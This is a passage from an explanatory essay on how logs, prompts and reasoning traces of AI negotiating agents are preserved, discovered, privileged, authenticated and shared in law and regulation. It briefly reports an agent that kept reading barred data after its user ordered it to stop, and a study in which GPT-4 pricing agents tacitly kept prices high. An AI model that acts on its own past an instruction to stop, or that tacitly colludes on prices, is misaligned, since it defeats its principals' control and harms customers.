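The firm then issues a legal hold. For email, this means telling employees not to delete anything relevant and switching off automatic deletion. For an agent's records, the firm also has to notify the engineers who set the deletion timers and preserve old versions of the system prompt, saved tool results and any notes the agent rewrites as it works. The e-discovery company HaystackID advises firms to name agents in their standard hold notices and to ask employees which agents they used, including on personal accounts.

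Telling the agent itself to stop may not be enough. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Capconvert v. Brown*, in which a California court had barred a former employee from using any AI agent built with his old employer's data. He told his agent to stop working and to disable its scheduled jobs, but it kept reading the data in what he called a background process. In July 2026 a magistrate judge found that he had violated the order and rejected his distinction between the agent's conduct and his own. That order was not a legal hold, but a court could rule similarly against a firm whose agent kept deleting old logs after a hold, so someone has to check that the deletions have stopped.

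### What each side can ask for

Rule 34 lets the dealer request every message, instruction, approval, tool result and reasoning trace from the 40 trades. The adviser then normally has 30 days to respond or object. K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026) explains that Rule 26(b)(1) allows a party to obtain material that is relevant, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged, and that a new type of electronic file is not exempt just because it is new.

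The messages and final terms are plainly relevant. The adviser might argue at trial that the final terms are complete and that earlier messages can't add a minimum to them, but it can't withhold the messages now on that ground.

Traces are easier to dispute. American courts generally give a contract's words the meaning a reasonable person in the other side's position would take from them, so the adviser could object that its agent's private text is irrelevant. But if one side knew what the other meant by an unclear phrase, a court may adopt that meaning. A trace in which the adviser's agent took "in size" to mean at least $20 million could therefore matter a great deal if the court treats what the agent wrote as something the adviser knew. The dealer doesn't have to win that argument before it gets the trace.

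To judge proportionality, a court weighs the cost of a request against the amount at stake and the likely value of the material. If the adviser's agent wrote half of the 96 messages in each trade, the 40 trades produced about 1,920 passages of reasoning. A lawyer who spent two minutes on each would need 64 hours, or $25,600 at $400 an hour. A judge could well accept that expense in a $1.4 million case. A demand for every negotiation that the dealer's agents conducted with any customer that year would be much harder to defend.

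In September 2025, the court in the copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI refused to make the New York Times hand over prompts and outputs from its internal AI tool. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) reports that the court found them irrelevant to the core copyright issues and, in any case, too expensive to review because there were tens of thousands of entries.

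On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed. She refused to reconsider in early December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI had offered to produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the full sample in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Even logs without the publishers' content could bear on OpenAI's fair use defense. Wang relied on three safeguards for users' privacy, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identities, and a protective order limiting how the parties could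 use the data.

ChatGPT's logs in that case recorded the conduct in dispute, and the newspaper's prompts didn't. The traces from the 40 trades look much more like the logs in that respect.

A protective order would also be the dealer's main defense for the trade secrets in its system prompt, but the adviser's lawyers may want an AI agent to read the dealer's files for them. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports a December 2026 ruling in *Airbnb v. Tillman*. The protective order required anyone who intended to submit confidential material to an AI tool to first certify certain safeguards in writing, including the ability to delete the material from the tool. Alan Tillman, who represented himself, let an agent read Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and argued that he had uploaded nothing. The magistrate judge held that giving the agent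 access was submission. Tillman also conceded that he couldn't certify how the AI company's retention and backup systems worked, and most law firms would find that just as hard to certify.

Experts who test an agent may also have to disclose their prompts. If the adviser hired an expert to restart its agent from message 57 a hundred times, the dealer would want to see the prompts the expert used. In November 2026, a Connecticut federal judge upheld an order to disclose the prompts that an expert's team had used to pick documents for her to review, because the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the team had kept no complete record of them. The adviser's expert should log everything from the first test onward.

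### When a vendor holds the log

Rule 34 covers only what is in a party's "possession, custody, or control". If the adviser rents its agent and the traces are on the vendor's servers, the argument will be about control. HaystackID, drawing on the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, describes three tests that federal courts use:

| Test | Does the adviser control the vendor's traces? |
|---|---|
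| Legal right | Yes, if it can demand them, for instance under its contract |
| Legal right plus notice | The same, but if it can't demand them it must tell the dealer who has them |
| Practical ability | Yes, if it could get them in practice, for instance by asking |

The Sedona Conference prefers the legal-right test and lists the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, among the courts that use it. Federal courts in New York have generally used the practical-ability test. A firm may be able to export its chat history by clicking a button, which arguably gives it a legal right to that history. It has less access to the vendor's internal telemetry.

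The legal-right test spares parties from having to produce files that a vendor is entitled to refuse them. But it rewards an adviser for signing a contract that gives it no access to its own agent's traces. The dealer could still subpoena the vendor under Rule 45, although the Stored Communications Act may stop the vendor from disclosing the contents of communications without the account holder's consent. The practical-ability test seems better for rented agents, because the adviser chose the vendor and the vendor will answer its customer's request.

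This split between the user and the vendor may become common. In August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit decided on a preliminary record that a person who sends Perplexity's shopping agent to Amazon is the one accessing Amazon's computers. The ruling was narrow and concerned anti-hacking law. But HaystackID points out that the person who answers for an agent's conduct may hold only a small part of its records, while a company outside the lawsuit holds the rest. That month, HaystackID still described the first motion to compel an agent's logs as a future event.

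A vendor that isn't a party to the lawsuit also has no duty to obey the adviser's legal hold. The adviser can ask it to stop deleting records, but forcing it to stop generally requires a subpoena or a court order. Where the AI company is itself the defendant, judges have ordered it to preserve large amounts of data. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had chosen deletion or a privacy law required it, according to National Law Review. The court ended the blanket duty that October, but the data already saved remained accessible. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

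A judge in another copyright case ordered a sample preserved instead. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic must keep 500 million randomly selected records from two periods, plus any from those periods that contain certain search terms. If a firm rents its model, such an order could preserve prompts that the vendor was supposed to erase under the firm's own schedule.

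### Privilege

A party can withhold some relevant material, mainly confidential communications with its lawyer for legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a lawsuit (work product). The traces from the bond trades are neither, because the agent produced them while buying bonds. The risk comes when the portfolio manager later asks an AI model whether the firm has a good case, because that conversation may not be protected either.

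After a grand jury subpoena, the financial executive Bradley Heppner used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on his possible defense against fraud charges, and he later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them. He found that attorney-client privilege didn't apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff also found that Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude in the sense the privilege requires, since his lawyers hadn't told him to use it, but called this question perhaps a closer one. The reports weren't work product either, because no lawyer had asked for them and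 they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

Rakoff left room for a different result if counsel had directed the use, writing that Claude might then arguably have functioned like a trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. A business contract that forbids training and disclosure would also weaken the point about confidentiality, though Claude still wouldn't be a lawyer. Other judges don't have to follow him. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a ruling from the same month that protected AI-assisted work product. The plaintiff there was preparing her own case without a lawyer, so the two decisions conflict less than they first appear to.

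A footnote in *Heppner* may matter more for negotiating agents than the main holding. Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed had come from his lawyers in confidence, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Suppose the dealer's lawyer writes a memo advising that the dealer's standard terms don't clearly allow minimum sizes, and an engineer pastes the whole memo into the agent's system prompt. On Rakoff's reasoning, the dealer might lose the privilege if the AI vendor's terms resembled those in *Heppner*. The engineer should put only the resulting instruction in the prompt, not the legal advice behind it.

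### What happens when records are missing

Rule 37(e), in force since December 2015 in its present form, takes a judge through several questions. Grimm lists the findings that have to come first:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because it anticipated a lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through additional discovery?

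The rule authorizes sanctions only if every answer is yes. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as requiring payment for extra discovery or letting the jury hear about the deletion. Harsher sanctions require that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavorable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case with a dismissal or default judgment.

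The intent requirement resolved a disagreement among federal appeals courts. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) recounts that before 2015, several of them allowed a jury to assume that evidence a party had lost through negligence was unfavorable to that party. According to JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation*, the committee that drafted the rule noted that "reasonable steps" doesn't mean perfection. That standard is more forgiving than the one the SEC applied to Qatalyst.

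Three judges have applied these ideas to Google's internal chats. For years, Google's system deleted many chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on, and Google left that choice to employees even after it had to preserve evidence for antitrust cases. In March 2023, Judge James Donato in San Francisco found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation over its app store. At the trial of Epic Games's case that December, he told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury ruled for Epic.

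The other two judges sat without juries. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in the Google search case, declined to impose sanctions because they wouldn't have changed his conclusion on liability, but he warned that Google might be sanctioned next time. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in the advertising case, also found Google liable without needing an inference from the lost chats, though she thought its conduct might well be sanctionable. The absence of a jury probably explains much of the difference in outcome, because a judge who already has enough evidence has little need for a presumption about what is missing, while a jury might decide the case on it.

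### A lost message and a lost trace

The answer to the third question depends on which layer of the agent's record is lost. If the adviser loses message 58, the dealer may still have its copy, in which case the information is replaceable and Rule 37(e) provides no sanction. But if the adviser loses the trace in which its agent read that message, only a vendor might have another copy, and rerunning the agent wouldn't recover the original.

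Case law mostly supports this. In *Living Color v. New Era Aquaculture* (2016), a defendant had deleted text messages that he should have kept, but the plaintiff had obtained most of them from another source. The Florida court treated only the missing messages as lost and imposed no sanction. Google's employees, by contrast, had been sending chats to each other, so no counterparty had a copy.

*CAT3 v. Black Lineage*, decided in New York in 2016, adds an exception. The plaintiffs had apparently altered the sender addresses in some emails, but the originals still existed. Magistrate Judge James Francis held that the originals didn't fully replace what was lost, because the existence of two versions cast doubt on both. He barred the plaintiffs from relying on their version and made them pay costs. So if the adviser had edited "in size" out of its copy, it might still face sanctions even though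 the dealer had the original. The decision partly answers a question raised in Ward and Smith's *Spoiler Alert*, which noted that the rule doesn't appear to address a party that tries to destroy evidence and fails. Francis thought he could also punish such conduct under a court's inherent powers. But according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, the drafting committee meant the rule to exclude those powers for the losses it covers.

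The adviser might reply that traces are unreliable, so the dealer lost little. That argument partly helps the adviser on the question of harm, but a trace that mentioned a minimum might have decided the case. Once a dispute seems likely, each firm should therefore save its traces first, because they usually have the shortest deletion timers and no second copy.

### A log that deletes after 30 days

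Suppose the adviser's system erases every trace after 30 days. When its lawyer sends the letter on March 20, the traces of any trade before about February 18 have already gone, and the March 16 traces will go on April 15. What follows depends on who knew what, and when:

| What happened | Probable result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Neither firm expects a dispute until July 2029 | No sanction, since the traces went before any duty began |
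| The adviser sends the letter but forgets the timer | Measures to cure the harm to the dealer, if there was any |
| A manager reads the March trace, sees that it helps the dealer and lets the timer run | A presumption against the adviser, or dismissal of its claim |
| The adviser orders a hold, tells its vendor at once and checks, but a fault erases the traces anyway | Probably no sanction, because it took reasonable steps |

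In the second case, the judge might let the dealer tell the jury that the adviser erased its agent's reasoning while preparing to sue. The judge might also stop the adviser from claiming that its agent never interpreted "in size" as a minimum.

A 2006 version of the rule, which e-Discovery Team reprints, protected a party from most sanctions if it lost files through "the routine, good-faith operation of an electronic information system". The current rule has no such blanket protection. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2020), a California federal judge ended the case by ruling against a startup that had, among other things, left a 90-day email deletion setting running after the lawsuit began and moved its staff to disappearing messages. Kilpatrick warns that the short default retention periods on AI vendors' platforms can quickly turn an honest oversight into the same kind of problem.

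If the dealer deleted message 58 after one year, it would violate the SEC's three-year recordkeeping rule. But according to the committee's note to Rule 37(e), that violation doesn't by itself establish that the dealer had a duty to preserve the message for a particular lawsuit.

Some firms go further and choose zero data retention, under which the AI vendor stores no prompts or outputs after processing, with some exceptions. If the firm keeps no copy either, a court has nothing to order it to produce. A firm that made this choice for ordinary reasons, long before any dispute, faces little risk under Rule 37(e).

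Prosecutors may be less lenient about missing records. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how they should judge companies' compliance programs for AI. Robinson (2026) reports that prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and what the system did, and whether zero data retention was reasonable given the risks. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but an adviser that lets an agent spend $20 million without keeping its instructions or tool results would have trouble explaining why that was reasonable.

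### Getting the log admitted

A party with a log must still authenticate it before a jury can see it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is what the party says it is. For machine records, Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to meet this standard by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Critics say this provision confuses authenticity with reliability. But the reporter for the committee on evidence rules has warned that repealing the provision could have unintended effects on simple machine records, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

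Rule 902 can save the party from calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a system generated the record by a process that works accurately. Under Rule 902(14), the person certifies that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. The adviser's engineer could sign one certificate about how the gateway archives messages and another about the copy of message 83 shown in court. The adviser must give the dealer advance notice and a chance to object. Neither certificate would establish that the log is complete or that what the agents wrote was true.

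If the dealer claims that the adviser invented message 83, which allowed changes to the quantity, the present rules require only a modest showing of authenticity from the adviser, and the jury decides. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such disputes but is holding it back. Under that rule, the party alleging fabrication would first need some evidence that generative AI had fabricated the item, and the other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) notes that only fifteen judges in a survey had dealt with deepfakes. A signed message or receipt would settle most of these disputes far sooner.

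Another proposal, Rule 707, would apply to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The judge would test its reliability much as for a human expert. Message 58 would fall outside this rule, because the dealer would offer it to show what its agent proposed. The rule could apply if the adviser used its agent's calculation that 98.40 was a fair market price for $14 million. The latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reached its answer. Under the draft's note, judges would look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If the rule took effect, a firm with poor logs could find it harder to use its own agent's analysis.

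Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 won't take effect soon. The committee published a first version in August 2025, rewrote it after mixed comments, and decided in May 2026 not to publish the revision yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date more than three years away. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee planned an October symposium on whether either rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

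### Is an agent's offer hearsay?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party uses to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. An offer isn't hearsay, even when a human trader makes it. The words "can do 98.40 in size" matter because saying them changed the parties' legal position, whether or not they were true.

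The federal rule also defines a statement as a person's assertion, so text that an agent composes probably falls outside it. Furman's committee agrees that the hearsay rule likely doesn't apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process. If a human trader had written that another buyer was offering 98.45, the dealer normally couldn't use that message to prove that the buyer existed. If the dealer's agent wrote the same sentence, the hearsay rule might not keep it out, even though the agent could have invented the buyer. The adviser would have to attack the sentence as unreliable, and would need the dealer's tool results to do so.

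A person's statement is still theirs when an agent repeats it, so if the agent copied a trader's note about the rival buyer into its message, the note would still be the trader's statement. Lawyers will need to know which sentences the agent wrote and which it repeated, and only the prompt and tool results are likely to show that.

### Narrower disclosure in England and the EU

In England's business courts, each side normally first discloses the main documents it relies on, and the court approves wider searches only on defined issues. A party must also disclose documents it knows will hurt its case, and both sides must suspend deletion once they know they may be in a lawsuit. The adviser would have to disclose a trace that mentioned a $20 million minimum if it knew the trace existed. If nobody had looked, the trace might stay undisclosed unless the court ordered a search that covered it.

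Most EU countries have no general discovery. In Germany, a judge can order a party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to, but usually won't allow a broad search for useful evidence. The dealer could therefore ask for message 58 by its number, but would struggle to ask for a trace it had never seen, even if the adviser had kept all of it.

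## Who should be allowed to see the records?

A lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to see an agent's records, and most people who have a reason to see them aren't suing anyone. These people need different material and could do different kinds of harm with it. The dealer's compliance officer may want to read the system prompt right away, an SEC examiner may want a year of messages, and a driver whose brakes failed may want to know what two purchasing agents wrote about the alloy.

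### The two firms

The dealer's own supervisors need every layer of the record, from the instructions to the tool results, and they can see whatever the firm saved or its vendor agreed to hand over. Their main difficulty is finding the right entries. In simulated incidents, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for actions that a software control had checked and for tasks that one agent had passed to another. Searching by labeled fields returned only relevant entries. With a plain text search, only about 1 result in 77 was relevant for the checked actions and 1 in 13 for the passed tasks.

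Other employees should see much less. The adviser's log shows at ten in the morning that the firm is about to buy $20 million of a certain bond, and anyone who reads it could buy the bond first and sell it at a higher price. The firm should therefore record who reads the log.

The counterparty already has the messages and the final terms. If it loses them, it generally has no right to a copy unless it sues or its trading agreement grants that right. There is a good case for giving it one, because returning a message to the firm that sent or received it reveals nothing new. With that right, the dealer in the month-40 dispute could have asked for message 58 as soon as the adviser demanded the $35,000.

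Disclosing the internal layers, by contrast, would affect the next negotiation. If the adviser could read the dealer's system prompt after the trade, it would learn to ask for $20 million first and cut the order later. If the dealer learned that the manager would have paid 98.75, it might not offer 98.40 again. A single trade's limit loses most of its value within days, but the dealer's rule about blocks stays valuable until the dealer changes it.

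People have somewhat stronger rights to see the records than companies do. Under the GDPR, a freelance designer whose agent bargained with a carmaker's agent can ask the carmaker for a copy of the personal data it holds about the designer. That could include notes the carmaker's agent made for itself, though the carmaker may withhold parts that would reveal trade secrets.

### An auditor and an injured driver

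An independent auditor needs outside lists to sample from, access to all layers of the sampled negotiations, and permission to ask counterparties for their copies. Today an auditor hired by the firm sees what the contract allows. An auditor who works for several dealers would also learn how each one sets prices. It would be safer for the auditor to read the entries on the dealer's own system and take away only the findings and the hashes of the entries checked. The auditor's report should also mention any access the dealer refused, since the dealer is paying for the audit.

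The injured driver is in the weakest position. The driver wants message 71, about the weaker alloy, but may not know that agents negotiated the part. Normally the driver has to sue the carmaker first, then demand the messages from it or subpoena them from the supplier. English courts can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before a claim begins, but American federal courts allow very little disclosure that early.

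The files shouldn't be open to anyone who claims an injury, because a rival could invent a complaint to learn what the carmaker pays for brakes. But the driver most urgently needs the files to be preserved, which doesn't require showing them to anybody. A credible letter about the accident may oblige the carmaker to stop deleting its files. The supplier may have no such duty if nobody has threatened to sue it, so the carmaker should have to forward the notice to the supplier.

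### How a regulator reaches records in the cloud

The SEC can examine a broker-dealer's records without filing a lawsuit, and FINRA can demand them from its members. Access is harder when the records are on another company's servers. Rule 17a-4(i) requires a company that stores records a dealer must keep to file a signed undertaking with the SEC. In the traditional version, the company agrees to let SEC staff examine the records and to provide copies promptly.

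That version suited a warehouse storing boxes of records, but a cloud provider often can't read what its customers store. In 2022 the SEC therefore added an alternative for dealers with independent access, meaning they can reach their records without the provider's help. Under this alternative, the provider acknowledges that the records belong to the dealer. It also promises to help SEC staff, or a trustee winding up a failed dealer, examine or download the records as far as it can, and not to obstruct them.

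SIFMA wants the SEC to abolish Rule 17a-4(i). It says that some cloud providers refuse to sign the undertaking the rule requires, so a dealer must choose between a secure service and full compliance. It adds that investment advisers have no such requirement, that the SEC can already penalize a dealer or its executives for withholding records, and that the SEC has rarely, if ever, used an undertaking to get documents from a provider.

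The complaint about access applies much more to the traditional undertaking than to the alternative, since a provider that can't decrypt a file can still promise not to block access to it. Rare use is also weak evidence against a rule meant for emergencies. If a dealer collapses and stops paying its cloud bill, fining it won't stop the provider from closing the account and deleting message 58. But SIFMA has a point about the refusals, because an undertaking that providers won't sign protects nobody. Providers might more readily accept a narrower duty to preserve the files for some months after a dealer fails.

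If the vendor of a dealer's AI agent holds the only copy of the messages, the vendor would presumably have to sign too. No equivalent rule applies to the adviser, which would have to get the same promises by contract.

### Separate logs, a shared log or a central collection

Who can see the records also depends on who holds them.

| Arrangement | Who can read message 58 | Main advantage | Main weakness |
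|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its own log | The two firms, and others on request | Prompts and limits stay inside each firm | A regulator has to collect and match many files |
| The firms share one log | Everyone with access, and the operator | One agreed text and one order of messages | Rivals on the same log may see each other's prices |
| A central body collects everything | The body and the regulators it admits | Patterns across many firms become visible | High cost, and one target for thieves |

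Two firms that keep separate logs and exchange hashes of them gain little from a shared log. But separate logs work badly when an investigator wants to follow conduct across a whole market. US stock regulators long had to combine several audit trails and data feeds in different formats, a process that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls cumbersome, slow and prone to error. After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the SEC found that the data were not good enough to reconstruct the day's orders fully.

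### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC therefore ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central collection of records on orders for US stocks and listed options. The exchanges and FINRA declared it complete in July 2024. Exchanges and broker-dealers report when an order begins, where they send it, and any change, cancellation or trade that follows. The system links these events into a history of each order. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) says it uses the data to look for insider trading, market manipulation and firms that trade ahead of their customers, and that it now has to request less data from firms.

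The bond trade wouldn't appear there, because corporate bonds are outside its scope. Dealers report completed bond trades to a separate FINRA system, which doesn't collect records of the negotiations.

In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year and collect about 14.6 trillion records. By 2024 it was collecting 154 trillion events, and the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Cuts reduced that budget to $188 million, according to National Law Review, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. These figures exclude the firms' own reporting costs.

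Even the first 2025 budget is only about $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume. The large dealer in the storage example would add 2.5 billion messages a year, so by count alone a system of this size could take in the messages of 60,000 such dealers. The format of agents' negotiations is a harder problem for central collection than their volume, because the audit trail works on defined fields, such as price and size, and much of what agents write is free text.

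In January 2026 the SEC also exempted from collection certain electronic replies to requests for a quote, when the replying firm must take a further step before a trade can happen. If the two firms had been trading a stock, message 58 might well have been such a reply. The SEC reasoned that regulators would still see the orders that led to a trade, and that collecting the replies wasn't worth the difficulty and cost. That may be true for most surveillance, but the words "in size" came before the final terms, and a customer whom an agent repeatedly refuses to serve may leave no order.

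#### Privacy

The audit trail's original design included customers' Social Security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. The SEC began exempting firms from reporting this data in 2020, and in January 2026 it allowed the operators to delete what they still had. Each customer still has a code that links their trades across brokers, and the system must support at least 3,000 users at once. The American Securities Association, a trade group, therefore wants to abolish the codes too.

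In July 2026 the association pointed to an SEC employee who had let her son look at a confidential investigation on her screen. He posted a screenshot online. InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) notes that the data came from the SEC's case system, not the audit trail. The incident still shows that technical defenses don't stop a careless insider. An inspector general's audit bears more directly on the audit trail. Gillison reported for Reuters that the audit found an "elevated" risk of leaks and that the SEC had not taken steps to detect and prevent them during the period under review.

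Another worry is that old data will be put to new uses. The rules allow only regulatory uses, so private litigants, including injured investors, can't search the audit trail. The rules also bar commercial use, though an exchange may use the data it reported itself. *Government in the Dark*, by the trade group SIFMA, objects even to the SEC using the data to write major rules. That seems too broad, since a regulator should look at evidence before it changes a rule. But an agency that collected AI agents' private instructions would need much tighter limits.

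#### The SEC's plan to take over

Joint management has gone badly. The plan's 28 members have one vote each, and important decisions need 19 votes. FINRA says that four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the votes and that two groups can block a decision. The system still had no permanent funding model eleven years after the first proposal. A federal court threw out one funding model in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). FINRA has an interest here, since it has only one vote but oversees more than 40 percent of US stock trading volume. Its point about vetoes would still apply to any log that competitors run together.

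On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take control of the Consolidated Audit Trail. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) explains that the SEC would repeal the 2012 rule and have exchanges and broker-dealers report much the same data directly to the SEC or a company it chooses. Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's budget. Randall puts the savings at more than $100 million a year. That is about two thirds of the audit trail's 2026 budget, so the figure may include cuts the SEC has already made.

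The proposal would also require most firms to keep their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would keep logs of these clock checks for at least three years. A similar rule could apply to agents that negotiate bonds. Comments on the SEC proposal are due by January 25, 2027. SEC chairman Atkins had already written in August, in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026), that the transition would probably last until late 2027.

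If the SEC controlled the system, one body would be responsible for both its design and its cost. This would do less for privacy, because the agency that investigates people would also own the database. Funding would also depend on Congress every year.

### Price-fixing by agents

Competition authorities would have good reason to want agents' logs. US law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it doesn't forbid prices that just move together, so an investigator needs evidence of an agreement. People who fix prices can meet in a restaurant and write nothing down, but if two dealers' agents agreed never to sell a bond below 98.60, the agreement would be in their messages.

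But agents may keep prices high without exchanging any messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products in a simulated market for 300 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, but each saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. In the basic version of the market, each product cost $1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92.

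The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices generally ended up above the competitive level. Neither prompt told the agents to collude. Prices were lower when the prompt mentioned that a seller who undercuts the competitor usually sells more. The agents' notes suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because they feared a price war.

GPT-4 is an old model, and real markets have more sellers and less predictable customers. The experiment still shows a limit of message archives, because the two sellers sent each other no messages for an investigator to find. The useful evidence was in their prompts and notes. Even with it, a prosecutor might have no case, since two agents that separately decide not to cut prices haven't clearly agreed to anything.

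Sharing logs creates a different danger, because competitors could use each other's private data to set prices. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their leases and that it used one landlord's data to recommend another's rents. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing in a settlement proposed in November 2025. Under its terms, the software could no longer use rivals' private data to recommend current rents, and it could train on private data only if the data was at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance.

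If ten bond dealers wrote their agents' negotiations to a log that all ten could read, each would learn what the others were quoting and could offer customers only slightly more than the next-best price. This could happen without anyone intending it, and even without a shared log if all ten rented agents from one vendor that trained its model on their combined records. The dealers should therefore forbid the vendor to use one dealer's negotiations to benefit another.

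A 12-month delay would make most bond quotes harmless to disclose. It would do little to make the dealer's rule about $20 million blocks safe, because that rule could still apply years later. Instructions and reasoning traces therefore shouldn't go into a log that rivals share. Regulators can collect the same material with less risk if they don't pass it back to the market.

### Showing part of a log

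A firm can let outsiders check an excerpt from its log without opening the whole log to them. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry has an encrypted part with the content and a short readable part. The readable part includes the entry's number, time, tool name and a hash of the content.

Suppose the dealer wants to show an auditor only message 58 from a batch of 100 entries. It gives the auditor the key for that entry and the seven hashes from the Merkle tree. The auditor decrypts the message with the key, then uses the hashes to check it against the value the dealer filed with an outside party. The software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, and the calculation can't practically be reversed, so the auditor can't use one entry's key to open the other 99.

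The dealer can also prove that an entry existed at a certain time without handing over its key. That would show that a manager's approval came before the trade, if the readable part identified the entry as an approval.

The method has several weaknesses:

- A court or regulator that compels the dealer to hand over the batch key can open all 100 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the protection works only in a cooperative audit.
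- The readable parts reveal something by themselves. A rival could see how often the dealer's agent looked up prices, and when.
- Hashes of short entries are easy to guess. If an entry contains only a price between 90 and 110, someone can hash all 2,001 possible values and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.
- The keys are as important as the files. A dealer that loses or destroys the keys has in effect deleted the messages, so the keys need the same retention period.

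Cryptography can't stop the dealer from showing message 58, which helps it, and leaving out message 83, which doesn't. A reader could tell from the numbers that other entries were withheld, but not which of them mattered. The firms therefore need to agree in advance on what each kind of request covers, for instance every message in a disputed negotiation. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that the agreement must specify where the encrypted content is stored, because a proof is useless if nobody can get the entry it refers to.

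### When the firms are in different countries

Suppose the adviser is in New York and the dealer is in Frankfurt, with no US office. The SEC can get message 58 from the adviser, and the German regulator, BaFin, can get it from the dealer. Shared messages therefore cause little jurisdictional trouble, but the dealer's prompts and approvals exist only in Germany.

The SEC could ask BaFin for them. More than 120 securities regulators have signed an arrangement through IOSCO, their international association, to obtain records for one another's investigations. The arrangement covers securities enforcement, so it wouldn't help the carmaker or the injured driver. More directly, the SEC requires foreign broker-dealers and advisers that register with it to keep copies of their records in the United States or promise to deliver them on demand.

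Private lawsuits produce sharper conflicts. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* in 1987 that American judges may order a foreign party to produce documents even if its own country's law forbids it. Judges weigh factors such as how important the documents are and whether the information is available elsewhere. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The GDPR allows some transfers that are necessary for a legal claim, so the dealer could comply with a narrow request by sending the 40 relevant approvals with the traders' names replaced by codes, and using hashes to prove that it had changed nothing else. Sending a year of traces would be much harder to justify.

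Choosing a server in Frankfurt doesn't settle which country's law applies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US criminal investigators with the right court order can make a provider subject to US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. China forbids organizations to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. If the dealer were in Shanghai, the adviser should assume it might never see anything from the dealer's side except the messages it had received. Before the agents closed the deal, it would want its own complete copy of the records and the dealer's signed receipts stored outside China.

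## What changes when a party is a government?

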